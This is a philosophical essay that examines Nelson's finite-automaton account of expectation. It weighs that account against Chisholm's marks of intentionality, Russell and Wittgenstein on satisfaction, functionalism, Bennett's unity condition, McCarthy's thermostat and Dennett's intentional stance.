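The executive has to determine whether a state is winning. For a finite automaton this is easy, because we can work backwards from the accepting states. If the components could be any Turing machines, no executive could always do this, because it would then solve the halting problem, which no machine can solve. Given any Turing machine M and any input w, we can build a component N that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and accepts if M halts. The start state of N is winning exactly when M halts on w, so an executive that could always determine whether a state is winning could also determine whether any M halts on any w.

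The components must therefore be weaker than Turing machines, though being weaker isn't always enough. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that may write only on the part of the tape that held its input. A general procedure can determine whether such a machine accepts a given string, but none can determine whether it accepts at least one string. Nelson's limit, the pushdown automaton, is weak enough because a general procedure can determine whether it accepts at least one string.

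The restriction applies to the components but not to the executive, which Nelson held must be a Turing machine with a two-way tape, at least in "competence", meaning what its rules would allow if memory were unlimited. This was his main disagreement with Israel's review of *The Logic of Mind*, which had described the executive as a "[modified] Moore machine". A Moore machine is a finite automaton whose output depends only on its present state. Israel's version also has accepting states and may be nondeterministic.

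Nelson called this description "very misleading" and claimed that none of the central arguments of his book work for Moore machines. He also wrote as if Israel had applied the label to the whole superautomaton, though Israel had applied it only to the executive. Nelson is right about an executive that must handle any table someone might store in it. Such tables have no maximum size, and tracing paths through larger ones takes more memory, but a Moore machine has a fixed amount.

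But Nelson conceded that any executive in a real brain or computer would be a finite machine, and set this aside as "of little theoretical moment". This is surprising, because he wrote in *Machine Models for Cognitive Science* (1987) that a paper by Arthur Burks had long ago convinced him that "all natural human functions" are finite automata with output (a Moore machine is one kind), or that we can fruitfully model them as such.

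### The same device as a larger table

If the components are finite automata and nobody changes them, an ordinary finite automaton can do what the superautomaton does. This follows from Nelson's description and standard automata theory, though he does not draw the conclusion in his 1985 note.

With fixed components, an engineer can list the winning states before any input arrives and write the results into a larger table. Take a component with transition function δ. Keep its states, its start state and its accepting states, but add "?" to its alphabet as one more symbol. Then define a new transition function Δ, which gives a set of possible next states:

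Δ(q, s) = {δ(q, s)}, for every clear symbol s

Δ(q, ?) = the set of all states δ(q, s) that are winning, where s is any clear symbol

The result is a nondeterministic finite automaton, which accepts a string if at least one series of choices leads to an accepting state. Every series of letters the executive could pick corresponds to a series of moves in the new machine, and every series of moves comes from at least one series of picks. So the new machine accepts exactly the strings that the superautomaton has some chance of accepting.

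For the CAT machine, the only addition to the table is this column:

| State | Possible next states on "?" |
|---|---|
| q0 | q1 |
| q1 | q2 or q4 |
| q2 | q3 |
| q4 | q3 |
| q3 | none |
| d | none |

The new machine accepts eighteen strings: CAT, CAR, COB and fifteen others that contain at least one "?". The superautomaton accepts twelve of them every time and the other six (C?T, C?R, C?B, ??T, ??R and ??B) half the time. We can reproduce these chances just by giving each of the two moves from q1 a probability of one half.

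The same method works for several components if each state of the larger machine is a list with one state for each component. Ten components with six states each would give 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 lists, a large but finite number. The larger machine can also record which letter the device took the "?" to be. After CA?, both T and R lead to q3, so we would split q3 into one state for each letter and have each state output its letter, which makes the larger machine a nondeterministic Moore machine. So for fixed finite components, Israel's description was good enough, at least as an account of which strings the device accepts and how it reads them.

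Another consequence is more awkward for Nelson. Suppose that the executive skips the check for winning states and picks any of the six letters at random. It will sometimes pick a letter that leads to d, but no string gets accepted by way of d. Every string that the device could accept before, it can still accept, and it can't accept any new ones. The winning states therefore make no difference to which strings the device *can* accept. They affect only how often it succeeds:

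| Input | Chance of acceptance with the check | Chance with a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| CA? | 1 | 1/3 |
| C?T | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| ??? | 1 | 1/72 |

This is still a considerable benefit, and roughly the one we would want from an expectation. A person who expects a word can read smudged letters faster and more reliably than a person who guesses.

However, a machine can do better than the superautomaton without picking letters. Rabin and Scott's theorem implies that some deterministic automaton accepts the same eighteen strings. It needs seven states, one more than the original CAT machine. The extra state, which it enters after C?, allows for both A and O, so the machine accepts if T, R or B comes next. It accepts C?T every time, without an executive, a stored copy of its table or random choice. But it never takes the middle letter to be an A or anything else.

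### Whether "expectation" explains anything

A critic can now say that we can predict everything the device does from the larger table, without using the word "expectation". In that table, "?" is a seventh symbol with its own column, and the machine responds to it as definitely as it does to T. We call the symbol unclear because we know that it stands for a smudge. Many word-search programs return CAT when someone types C?T, and nobody supposes that the program has mistaken the question mark for an A.

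The best answer on Nelson's side is that the table lists the entries under "?" without explaining why the device has them. Each entry is a set of states, and six states form 64 possible sets, so six rows allow 64⁶ possible columns, or about 69 billion. The device has this particular column because these are the moves that keep acceptance possible.

The reason also has testable consequences. Suppose an experimenter changes the machine so that B leads from q4 to d, which removes COB from its vocabulary and means that q4 is no longer a winning state. If the stored copy of the table changes too, the executive stops picking O after C, and the superautomaton accepts C?T every time. Now suppose the experimenter makes the same change to a device that an engineer built directly from the larger table. Its "?" column stays as it was, so after C? the device still goes to q4 half the time and rejects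 C?T half the time. The two devices behaved alike on every input before the change, but they now differ because only the superautomaton's treatment of a smudge depends on what the rest of the machine can still accept.

If the stored copy did *not* change, the executive would keep picking O after C, although O could no longer lead anywhere. The executive could naturally be said to have a false description of its component, though in terms of the larger table nothing is false, because the device just has one set of moves rather than another.

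I find Nelson's side convincing up to a point, because the superautomaton has a feature that the larger table leaves out. But we can describe that feature without "expectation" or any other intentional word: the executive picks only those letters from which the component can still reach an accepting state. This description seems to do for the superautomaton what Chisholm's paraphrase did for the cash register. Nelson would not object, since he was looking for such a description. He and the critic can agree on all the facts about the device and still disagree about whether those facts amount to expecting.

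The CAT machine's moves don't depend on which states are accepting, so they don't depend on which states are winning either. In the superautomaton, however, being in a winning state changes what happens next. So if anything here expects a letter, it is more plausibly the whole superautomaton, with its executive and stored table, than the six-state CAT machine.

Nelson's remarks differ on whether intentionality requires unclear input. By his definition, an acceptor expects something whenever it is in a winning state, even if every symbol it reads is clear. But in *Naming and Reference* he also writes that without vagueness in the patterns that reach the senses "there would be no intentionality". He does say that a machine takes a clear symbol to be the symbol it is, but if a machine only ever reads clear symbols, this means only that it reads them. A CAT machine with six clean keys would then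 expect one of its three words without having any intentionality, although expecting was supposed to be a clear case of intentionality.

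## Whether accepting an input is having an expectation met

For Nelson's account to hold, the CAT machine's accepting when it reads a T in q2 must be the same kind of event as Anna's expectation coming true when the postman rings. If it is, sentences about what the machine expects should have the features that Chisholm found in sentences about what people expect.

### Chisholm's marks applied to the machine

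When the machine is in q2, a fair sentence to test is "The machine expects a T or an R."

This sentence has the first mark, because neither it nor its denial implies that another letter will come. The input may stop at CA. But sentences about many other things have this mark too. *Naturalizing intentionality* (not to be confused with Nelson's *Naturalizing Intentions*) gives the example of a stomach, whose purpose is to digest food. If no food comes, the purpose goes unfulfilled, yet a stomach isn't about anything. We can also replace the sentence about the machine with "If a T or an R comes next, the machine will accept." Chisholm counted a compound sentence as intentional only if one of its parts was, and neither part of this one is.

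The second mark requires a sentence that contains a whole clause, such as "The machine takes it that the last letter is a T." Suppose someone feeds printed cards to the superautomaton, and rain has smudged the R on the third card. The executive receives "?" while the component is in q2, and it happens to pick T. The machine has taken the letter to be a T, although it was an R. If the letter had been a smudged T, the executive might have picked R. So neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the letter was or wasn't a T, and the sentence has the second mark.

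This works only for smudges, because the machine can't take a clear T to be anything but a T. It also depends on which letter was on the card before it rained, and the string CA? doesn't include that information. Nelson therefore distinguishes the distal pattern, the thing in the world, from the proximal pattern it causes at the sense organs. Here the distal pattern is the printed R and the proximal pattern is "?".

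With this distinction, the machine can make both mistakes Jones made about his aunt. If the cards show CAB with a smudged B, the machine takes the B to be a T or an R and accepts, like Jones greeting a stranger as his aunt. If the cards show CAT with a smudged A, the machine may take the A to be an O and reject the word it was built to accept, like Jones walking past his aunt.

The third mark is harder to find. T is the twentieth letter of the English alphabet and R is the eighteenth. If the continuations the machine accepts settle what it expects, then a machine that expects T or R in q2 also expects the twentieth letter or the eighteenth, because a set has the same members however we describe them. The machine has no information about alphabetical order, just as Anna didn't know that the postman was the lottery winner. But it also has no information that people call this letter "T", so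 its lack of information doesn't favor either description.

### Two machines for the same words

Perhaps the finer distinction lies in how a machine accepts its words rather than in which words it accepts. For a deterministic machine, the accepted continuations depend only on the words it accepts and the letters read so far. This need not be true of a nondeterministic machine. For example, one such machine can move on reading C to any of three states, from which only AT, only AR or only OB, respectively, leads to acceptance. It accepts CAT, CAR and COB, as the original does, but after CA it may be in a state whose only accepted continuation is T, while the original still allows both T and R.

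So two machines can accept the same words and expect different things. However, the difference here is between T and R, two different letters. The third mark requires a difference between T and the twentieth letter, which are the same letter under two descriptions. Other differences between tables seem unrelated to content. For example, adding a spare dead state changes the table, but it would be odd if it changed how the machine's state presented a T.

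Nelson applied a more specific proposal to the ambiguous drawing of a cube. He starts with a machine that computes some function and prints its values. He then replaces each printed value with "yes" and puts "no" everywhere else. The result is an acceptor, and the original function is its base function. On his view, two acceptors that accept the same inputs differ in meaning if their base functions differ.

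To apply this to the CAT machine, suppose one machine prints each word it reads, and another prints the positions of its letters in the alphabet: 3-1-20 for CAT, 3-1-18 for CAR and 3-15-2 for COB. Neither function has a value for any other string. Once Nelson replaces the outputs, both machines accept the same three words. He could say that after CA the first expects a T or an R, while the second expects the twentieth letter or the eighteenth. The two descriptions would then no longer be interchangeable, and the sentence would have the third mark.

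But an engineer could build both machines with the same six states and the same moves, differing only in what they print. Without the printing, the two acceptors are identical. According to Nelson's own appendix, a single yes-or-no function can come from many base functions, in some cases infinitely many. So if base functions fix meaning, two identical devices could expect different things just because someone had once removed different printers from them.

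The proposal is more plausible if the second device still converts each letter into a number and then checks the numbers. But every device has to code its letters somehow. The usual computer code for a capital T is 84, and nobody concludes that a word processor presents T as the eighty-fourth of anything. The number 20 would present T as the twentieth letter only if the device used 20 as a position, for instance to work out which letter comes next in the alphabet. The CAT machine can't do this, though a machine that could might well have states with the third mark.

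### What Nelson counts as fulfilment

To pass Chisholm's test, Nelson also had to define fulfilling and disrupting. By his definition, an object x fulfils an acceptor A if and only if A is in a winning state and three things happen:

1. x causes a proximal pattern y.
2. A takes y to be some pattern z, which may be y itself.
3. A accepts z.

An object x disrupts A if A is in a winning state and x causes a pattern y, but A does not accept anything that it takes y to be.

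This definition doesn't require x to be what A expects. When Schmid takes the tall advance man for President Bush, the advance man fulfils Schmid's acceptor for Bush. Nelson accepts this result. He reads Chisholm's condition as covering both what fulfils an expectation and what someone *takes* to fulfil it, and he claims that his own definition covers both. In the first case the machine takes the proximal pattern to be just what it is, and in the second it replaces that pattern with another.

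I don't think Nelson's test separates real fulfilment from merely apparent fulfilment in the right place. Suppose that, because of a crossed wire, the B key sends the clear signal for T. Someone types C, A and B. The machine takes the signal to be just what it is and accepts, so by Nelson's test this is real fulfilment, although nobody pressed T or R. Suppose instead that the last letter is a smudged T and the executive correctly takes it to be a T. The right letter has come, but by the same test the machine has only taken something to fulfil its expectation. In the case of the smudged A, the right word came and the machine rejected it.

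So a machine can accept when what it expects has not occurred, and reject when it has. Nelson introduces a standard of correctness later, when he defines truth. He imagines an observer for whom every pattern is clear and every proximal pattern faithfully reproduces its object. For this observer, acceptance coincides with correctness, but only because Nelson has excluded the cases in which they differ.

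### Russell and Wittgenstein on satisfaction

Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein disagreed about whether what ends a mental state is what satisfies it. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell tried to explain desire without assuming that a creature has its goal in mind. A hungry animal moves about restlessly until it finds food, then eats and becomes quiet. Russell called such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. The cycle's purpose is the result that normally ends it in a period of quiet, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts.

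This theory is attractive partly because it explains how people can be wrong about what they want. A man may think he wants a new job and discover, when he gets one, that he is as restless as before. In the same book, Russell explained expectation differently, with images and beliefs about the future. But that explanation also involves a further experience when an expectation comes true, namely the feeling that this is what one expected.

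Wittgenstein attacked the theory in *Philosophical Remarks*, which he wrote in 1929 and 1930. He imagined wanting to eat an apple and being cured of the appetite by a punch in the stomach. His argument, in section 22, goes roughly as follows:

1. On Russell's theory, what someone wants is whatever would end his wanting.
2. Someone wants an apple, and a punch in the stomach would end his wanting.
3. So, on Russell's theory, he wants the punch.
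4. But he wants an apple, not a punch.
5. So Russell's theory is wrong.

The first premise is a little unfair to Russell. He made an exception for accidents that interrupt a cycle, and he required the creature's movements to *tend* to cause the result. Looking for an apple doesn't tend to cause punches. But we can change the example to allow for this. A man might pace around the kitchen whenever he wants a biscuit, and the pacing might usually make him lose his appetite before he finds one. His movements would then tend to end in a loss of appetite, followed by quiet, even though he wanted a biscuit.

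Russell held that some third thing, such as a feeling of satisfaction, connects a thought with the event that fulfils it, but Wittgenstein thought that the thought and the event were enough. If I wish for an apple, it is already settled that only an apple will fulfil my wish, whatever I feel afterwards. He returned to the topic in *Philosophical Investigations* (sections 437–445), observing that an event may stop my wishing without fulfilling my wish, and that I might not be satisfied even if my wish came true. He says that expectation and fulfilment make contact in language. We use the same words to say what we expect and to say that it has happened.

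### Giving the machine a punch

A similar argument counts against the idea that a state expects whatever leads to acceptance. Suppose the machine is a box of relays in state q2. A sharp knock would jolt the relays into the positions for q3 and so lead the machine to accept. The idea then implies that the machine expects a knock, which is absurd.

The mechanist's best reply is that "leads to acceptance" refers to transitions in the table, not to just any cause. The machine in q2 expects a T or an R because δ⋆(q2, T) and δ⋆(q2, R) are both in F. A knock isn't a string of letters, so it isn't a candidate. The table and the present state also determine, before the next letter arrives, that a T would lead to acceptance, and no feeling or other later event has to confirm it. This is close to what Wittgenstein wanted. I think the reply works for the knock.

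A smudge is more difficult because the machine does treat it as input. In the larger table, which includes a column for "?", a smudge leads from q2 to q3. If we read the machine's expectations off that table, it expects a T, an R or a smudge. The mechanist can avoid this by counting only the letters in the component's own alphabet. In the superautomaton, this restriction reflects a real difference, since the component stops at a smudge but not at a T. A device built directly from the larger table has no such difference, so excluding the smudge would be our decision.

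The reply about the knock also assumes that we know which table to use. If a knock always moves the relays from q2 to q3, the box also fits a table with an extra column for knocks. We leave that column out because we regard a knock as interference, much as Russell regarded some events as accidents. That choice is sensible, but the box's behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

Finally, acceptance doesn't have to look like fulfilment, since only the ordinary sense of "accept" suggests that something has gone as it should. An inspection machine may "accept" exactly the faulty bolts, because its "yes" signal opens the trapdoor to the scrap bin. By Nelson's definition, the machine expects faulty bolts, but a factory manager would more naturally say that it treats sound bolts as normal and reacts to the exceptions.

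### From taking to belief and desire

In *Toward Meaning*, a chapter of *The Logic of Mind*, Nelson (1989) writes that we can make some sense of mental attitudes and purposes by tracing them back to expectations, and expectations back to computational systems. Any weakness in his account of expecting therefore also affects his account of these attitudes and purposes.

According to Nelson, a person perceives that something is a dog if he realises an acceptor for dogs and the thing fulfils it. *Belief and Desire*, chapter VIII of the same book (Nelson 1989), describes perceptual belief as just accepting a sensible thing as a type. His 1992 book gives a fuller definition, in which Schmid believes that Rover is mangy if he perceives some object as Rover, perceives the same object as mangy, has connected the words "Rover" and "mangy" to the "yes" states of the right acceptors, and knows the sentence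 "Rover is mangy".

Nelson saw a gap here, because Schmid might perceive Rover and perceive something mangy without putting the two together. Nelson proposes that Schmid, or a friend, points at the animal. Schmid can then think "that is Rover" and "that is mangy", and the word "that" connects the two perceptions. Nelson calls this a rough hypothesis and leaves it to empirical research.

The 1992 definition also conflicts with Nelson's view that animals have beliefs although they lack speech. A dog may believe that its owner is at the door, but it doesn't know the sentence "My owner is at the door," so by that definition it has no such belief. The simpler formula, accepting a thing as a type, would include the dog. But then it is less clear how the dog combines two acceptances into one belief, since it has no word like "that".

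The definition also raises a question about mistakes. Suppose Schmid sees the advance man waving and believes that Bush is waving. The advance man fulfils both of Schmid's acceptors, since he is the one waving. Yet Schmid's belief is about Bush, who may be sitting in his car. The advance man can't be what makes the belief about Bush, so it must be about Bush because one of the acceptors is an acceptor *for Bush*. The theory therefore needs a separate account of what makes an acceptor an acceptor for Bush.

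Nelson begins with a condition that any good definition of desire should satisfy. If someone desires a certain outcome, then whenever he holds a relevant belief and acts on it, he expects that outcome. In Nelson's example, Schmid wants to stay dry, believes that getting under a tree will keep him dry, and gets under the tree, so he must expect to stay dry. Nelson thinks the algebraic theory of automata can be used to define "desire" and "act" so that this condition follows, though he adds the caveat "if this works as I think it does". On this approach, an intentional act differs from a mere bodily movement because it rests on a prior belief and an expectation of the outcome.

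This handles Wittgenstein's punch example better than Russell's theory did. The man who wants an apple doesn't go looking for a punch in the belief that it will get him an apple. But the condition seems false if "expects" has its ordinary meaning, since someone may buy a lottery ticket because he wants to win, without expecting to. In Nelson's weaker sense he does expect to win, so the weakness that made "winning state" a poor translation of "expecting" helps here.

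The condition also gives only what follows from a desire, not what is enough for one. A patient who goes to the dentist believing that the drilling will hurt expects pain but doesn't want it. To exclude her, one would have to say that she acts *in spite of* the pain and not *for the sake of* it, which looks like another way of saying that she doesn't desire it. Nelson would need to explain that difference in terms of automata too.

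Standing beliefs are those we hold even when nothing prompts them. Anna believes that Paris is in France while she is asleep. Nelson discusses such beliefs in the final section of chapter VIII, but he admits that a general theory of belief is a long way from his model of perception, and that he has "no very constructive theory to present". For some beliefs about things present to the senses, such as the belief that something nearby is a dog, he suggests that a simple on-off memory cell could store a trace of an earlier perception. But a standing belief has to do more than leave a trace, since Anna's belief about Paris can help her book a train, answer a quiz question or correct a friend.

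Nelson corrected his article *Naturalizing Intentions* in the three-page *Correction to ‘naturalizing intentions’* (1989), so his 1992 definitions are a better guide to his settled view than the article on its own.

### Conscious expectation

By 1988 Nelson had come to think that conscious attitudes might be beyond this method. *Mechanism and Intentionality* argues that a computational theory could in principle explain several other things that seem to resist analysis into parts: the perception of ambiguous figures, the meanings of words in a language, and the web of beliefs, desires and actions. But Nelson wrote that we don't seem able to get a theoretical grasp of the difference between a tacit belief and a conscious belief with feeling in it.

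Nelson thought that a computational theory could explain some skills that involve feeling, such as typing or playing the piano, where the person has sensations of movement at the edge of attention. He thought it couldn't explain a conscious attitude such as Anna's when she sits by the window and waits for the postman. He suggested that such attitudes are "perhaps absolutely holistic", meaning that we may not be able to build them up from simpler parts at all.

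Bender (1988), in *Knotty, knotty*, a reply to Nelson's paper, names qualia (what experiences feel like) and intentionality as two deep challenges for computational theories of mind. Nelson had hoped to explain intentionality without explaining feelings, but a conscious expectation involves both. If Anna's waiting is an ordinary expectation with consciousness added, Nelson may have explained the expectation and left only the consciousness unexplained. If instead conscious attitudes have no simpler parts, her waiting doesn't contain a tacit expectation of the kind his machines model, and he would have explained something else that we also call "expecting".

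The remaining tacit cases are also those where it is hardest to say exactly what someone expects. A woman might stumble because the bottom stair is missing. If she wasn't thinking about the stairs, she had put nothing into words that could connect her expectation with what would have fulfilled it. Her muscles were ready for something solid at a certain height, which could have been a stair or a sturdy box. Did she expect a stair, or just something that would bear her weight? Chisholm's third mark requires such questions to have an answer, and knowing that she was in a winning state doesn't provide one.

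## Whether a machine's beliefs and wants are in the eye of the observer

The question about the missing stair may have no exact answer. Some philosophers hold that we credit people and machines with beliefs, wants and expectations because doing so helps us predict them. "She expected a stair" and "She expected something solid" both predict the stumble, and on this view there may be nothing more to find out. Nelson thought instead that an acceptor's table and present state settle what it expects, however an observer interprets it. His view is close to functionalism, the doctrine that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning its causes and effects.

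### Mental states as states in a table

Hilary Putnam compared the states of Turing machines with human mental states in 1960, according to *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014). By 1967 he had turned the comparison into the hypothesis that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" rather than a state of the brain (Putnam, *The nature of mental states*, 1975). His model was a probabilistic automaton, whose table gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of current state and complete set of sensory inputs. The table does not specify what the states are made of.

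Putnam's main argument was that animals as different as a mammal and an octopus can share a mental state, such as hunger. If hunger were a physical and chemical state of the brain, every hungry animal's brain would have to be in that state, which he thought very unlikely. More plausibly, hunger is related to food, behaviour and other states in roughly the same way in both animals.

According to machine functionalism, the simplest version of the theory, every system with a mind fits at least one table of a suitable kind, and each type of mental state is one of the states in that table. Putnam, more cautiously, expected a table suitable for pain to include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience, so his hypothesis doesn't imply that every six-state machine has a mind.

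Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which identified mental states with dispositions to respond. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, recalls Putnam's example of perfect actors, who are in pain but would behave in every situation as if they weren't. A behaviourist has to deny that they are in pain, but a functionalist can cite their internal states to say that they are. Nelson also looked beyond behaviour when he allowed two acceptors that accept the same drawings to differ in meaning.

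One of several objections that Block and Fodor (1972) raised to machine functionalism in *What Psychological States are Not* is that an automaton is in exactly one state at a time. The CAT machine can't be in q2 and q4 together, but Anna can expect the postman, have a headache and believe that Paris is in France all at once. A defender could let each state in Anna's table stand for everything in her mind at that moment. Her expectation would then be something that many states in the table have in common, rather than a state itself, and the theory doesn't specify what those states have in common.

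A table also has a finite list of states, while there seems to be no limit to what a person could come to believe. Anyone who can believe that there are seven cats in the garden can believe that there are eight, and so on. The listed states also have no parts. The belief that it is raining and cold is obviously connected to the belief that it is raining, but calling them S17 and S18 doesn't capture that connection.

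Nelson avoids the problem that an automaton is in only one state at a time, because he attributes expectations to whole acceptors and lets many of them run in parallel. Unlimited beliefs are more of a problem for him, since a finite brain can hold only a limited number of acceptors. The continuations a state accepts help a little to explain how beliefs are structured. A state that accepts only T is stricter than q2, which accepts T or R, much as "It is raining and cold" is stricter than "It is raining". But this is a relation between sets of letters, which is much weaker than two beliefs sharing the concept of rain.

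Block and Fodor also argued that two creatures might match in every functional respect even if their experiences feel different or one of them feels nothing. Since Nelson set feelings aside, this argument doesn't affect his account of tacit expectation.

### A machine that "wants" a nickel

To illustrate machine functionalism, Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents, and refers readers to a 1975 paper by Nelson for comparison. It has two states:

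| Coin | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | No output; go to S2 | A Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | A Coke; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Block says we can get a crude picture of the theory by supposing that S1 is a desire for a dime and S2 a desire for a nickel. He adds that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine desires anything, and that their serious claim would be about a far more complex table.

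Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks that even the crude picture has "nothing to be said in its favor". Someone who wants a nickel might look under the sofa cushions or ask a friend, depending on what she thinks will work. The machine in S2 does nothing to get one, so Bennett argues that we can't explain anything it does there as an attempt to get a nickel by means it believes will work. The table also supports him. In S2, which records that a customer has paid half the price, the machine returns a nickel if someone puts in a dime, so it ends up five cents richer whichever coin it receives.

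The complaint is a little unfair to Block, who didn't take the example literally. But it still applies to a more complex table. Adding more coins, drinks and states would not make the machine any more like a creature with wants unless its behavior depended somehow on what would bring about a goal.

### Many routes to one goal

Bennett starts from the idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. We can describe a thermostat this way: it "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will achieve this, and closes the switch. But there is a simpler explanation. A thermostat meant to keep a room near 68 degrees closes its switch when its temperature falls to 66 and opens it when its temperature rises to 70. This single mechanism covers everything that the story about wanting covers, so Bennett concludes that the story is false.

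He generalises this into what he calls the unity condition. A system's beliefs and wants are genuine only if a single account in terms of one goal covers some class of its inputs and outputs, and no single mechanical generalisation covers that class. An animal that hunts rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and that runs, digs or keeps still as needed, meets the condition. In each of these episodes the animal has evidence that some movement will get it a rabbit, and this unites them. By contrast, if one simple mechanism links the position of a fly to the flick of a chameleon's tongue, we can explain the flick without saying that the chameleon wants anything.

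Bennett's condition is slightly weaker than a requirement that behaviour vary as the means to one goal vary. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still mean to catch them. Bennett replied that one kind of movement can be enough if a wide variety of sensory clues sets it off. He treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and as a matter of degree.

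Bennett also requires that the pattern explain something. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities for forty unrelated reasons. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. It is true that Joe hates every city he knows with a ward system, but that gives us no reason to think he will hate the next one he visits. In the same way, an animal's many ways of getting food explain nothing if they came together by chance. They do support predictions if evolution or a designer put them there because they get food, or if the animal can learn new ways of getting it.

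We don't have to count any mechanisms to see that the CAT machine fails this test. Suppose its goal is to accept. In q2, a T or an R would achieve that, but the machine does nothing to get one. A defender of Nelson could say that expecting isn't wanting, since Anna may expect rain without doing anything to bring it about. But her expectation still affects what she does before it rains, such as whether she takes an umbrella. Being in q2 makes no difference to what the CAT machine does until the next letter arrives.

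The superautomaton is a harder case. The letters it picks for smudges all serve one goal, which is to keep acceptance possible. However, the executive always finds the letter by searching the stored table, which seems to be a single mechanism. If so, the superautomaton fails the unity condition. There is a better case that the device an engineer built directly from the larger table passes, because it has a separate entry for each state and does no searching.

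This result is odd because the superautomaton adjusts when its vocabulary changes and the other device doesn't. The result depends on how we count mechanisms. The executive's search takes a different path through the table each time, and we could count each path as a separate mechanism. Bennett says mechanisms count as one if they differ only in the settings of a few parameters, which might cover both devices, but he doesn't offer a general rule.

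His demand for explanation gives a more sensible result. The sentence "It picks letters that keep acceptance possible" correctly predicts what the superautomaton will do after COB leaves its vocabulary, but makes a false prediction about the other device.

### What a thermostat believes

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) distinguished between whether it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and whether it is useful. The ascription is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is *useful* if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair it. McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to thermostats was legitimate but not very useful.

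His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes only three possible beliefs to it: "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no opinion to it about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo. The thermostat doesn't have to understand the phrase "too cold", which belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

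McCarthy gave an example of how talking about a machine's beliefs can be useful. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve and neither thermostat was mistaken, but each supposed belief gave him a definite possibility to check.

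He did not allow people to ascribe whatever beliefs they liked. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. McCarthy assessed the whole pattern of beliefs that B ascribes, using criteria such as these:

- The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, and include the obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They should change in a reasonable way as new observations come in.
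- The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The pattern should include no more beliefs than it needs to account for what the machine does. A stone that never changes or acts therefore has none.

If several patterns of belief fit a machine reasonably well, the machine believes only what all of them have in common. McCarthy compared finding such a pattern to breaking a cipher, where two different solutions are rare unless the message is very short.

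The CAT machine is like a very short message in that more than one pattern fits it. Its beliefs could be about the past, so that in q2 it believes that it has read CA, or about the future, so that in q2 it believes that a T or an R would complete a word. Both patterns change with each letter and fit the same moves, and neither is obviously more economical. If the machine has only the beliefs that appear in both patterns, it has neither of these. The criterion about goals can't decide between them, because the machine doesn't act to achieve anything.

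McCarthy and Bennett agree about how a thermostat works. McCarthy points out that different thermostats measure temperature in different ways, yet the same description in terms of beliefs fits them all. Bennett wants such a description to unify variety within a single system. McCarthy's point shows why it can be convenient to talk about what thermostats believe, but it gives us less reason to think that any one of them has a belief, because we could equally well describe what thermostats do without mentioning their insides or their beliefs.

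### Predicting a thing by ascribing beliefs to it

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts with the problem of playing chess against a computer. There are three ways to predict its next move. From the physical stance, we trace its circuits using the laws of nature. From the design stance, we work through its program and assume that nothing breaks. If the program is too complicated for that, we can adopt the intentional stance. We ask what the computer is trying to achieve and what information it has, and predict that it will make the most rational move. According to Dennett, this was already the only manageable way to predict the best chess computers.

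In 1971 Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict a chess computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and wants to it, but he did not claim that it really has them. We could call what we ascribe "Intentional whatnots" and our predictions would be the same. He later held that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted in this way, reliably and over a wide range.

Dennett says that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it, and that the choice of stance is pragmatic. But that choice doesn't determine whether our predictions come true. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this wouldn't tell us anything new about lecterns.

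We also gain nothing by taking the intentional stance towards the CAT machine, because its table has only thirty-six entries. The stance is more useful for the superautomaton. Someone who knew its three words but not how it worked could predict that it would complete CO? with a B. A rational reader would complete C?T with an A, but the superautomaton picks O half the time. Dennett could treat this like a weakness in a chess program and lower his estimate of how rational the device is.

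A more serious objection is that we might predict a system's behavior well without knowing enough about what goes on inside it. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, also by Block, describes Martians who behave just as humans do but have very different psychological mechanisms. Few people would conclude from this difference that the Martians have no thoughts. But Block also imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next reply. It would be as predictable as an intelligent speaker, yet its designers would have done all the thinking in advance.

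Such a store would be impossibly large, but the same problem already arises on a small scale. The superautomaton and the device built from the larger table differ inside but behave alike until someone changes their vocabulary. Dennett's test can therefore distinguish them only if we include predictions about the effects of such changes. On his view, how much a system's insides matter depends partly on how wide a range of predictions we demand.

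### The coin tester that went to Panama

Dennett also used a vending machine's coin tester to argue that content depends on what a device is for. The tester accepts US quarters, so he called it a "two-bitser," after the slang term for a quarter. A quarter puts it into a state he labels Q, which we might say means "This is a US quarter." Sometimes a slug (a worthless metal disc) also puts it into Q, and sometimes it rejects a genuine quarter. We call these mistakes because its makers and users want it to detect quarters. Nothing in the mechanism itself makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

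Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, US mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters. The designs differ, but a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, the same physical state, which Dennett calls QB, now means "This is a quarter-balboa."

| What goes in | Response | As a quarter detector in the US | As a quarter-balboa detector in Panama |
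|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Accepts | Correct | Mistaken |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts | Mistaken | Correct |
| Slug that fools the device | Accepts | Mistaken | Mistaken |

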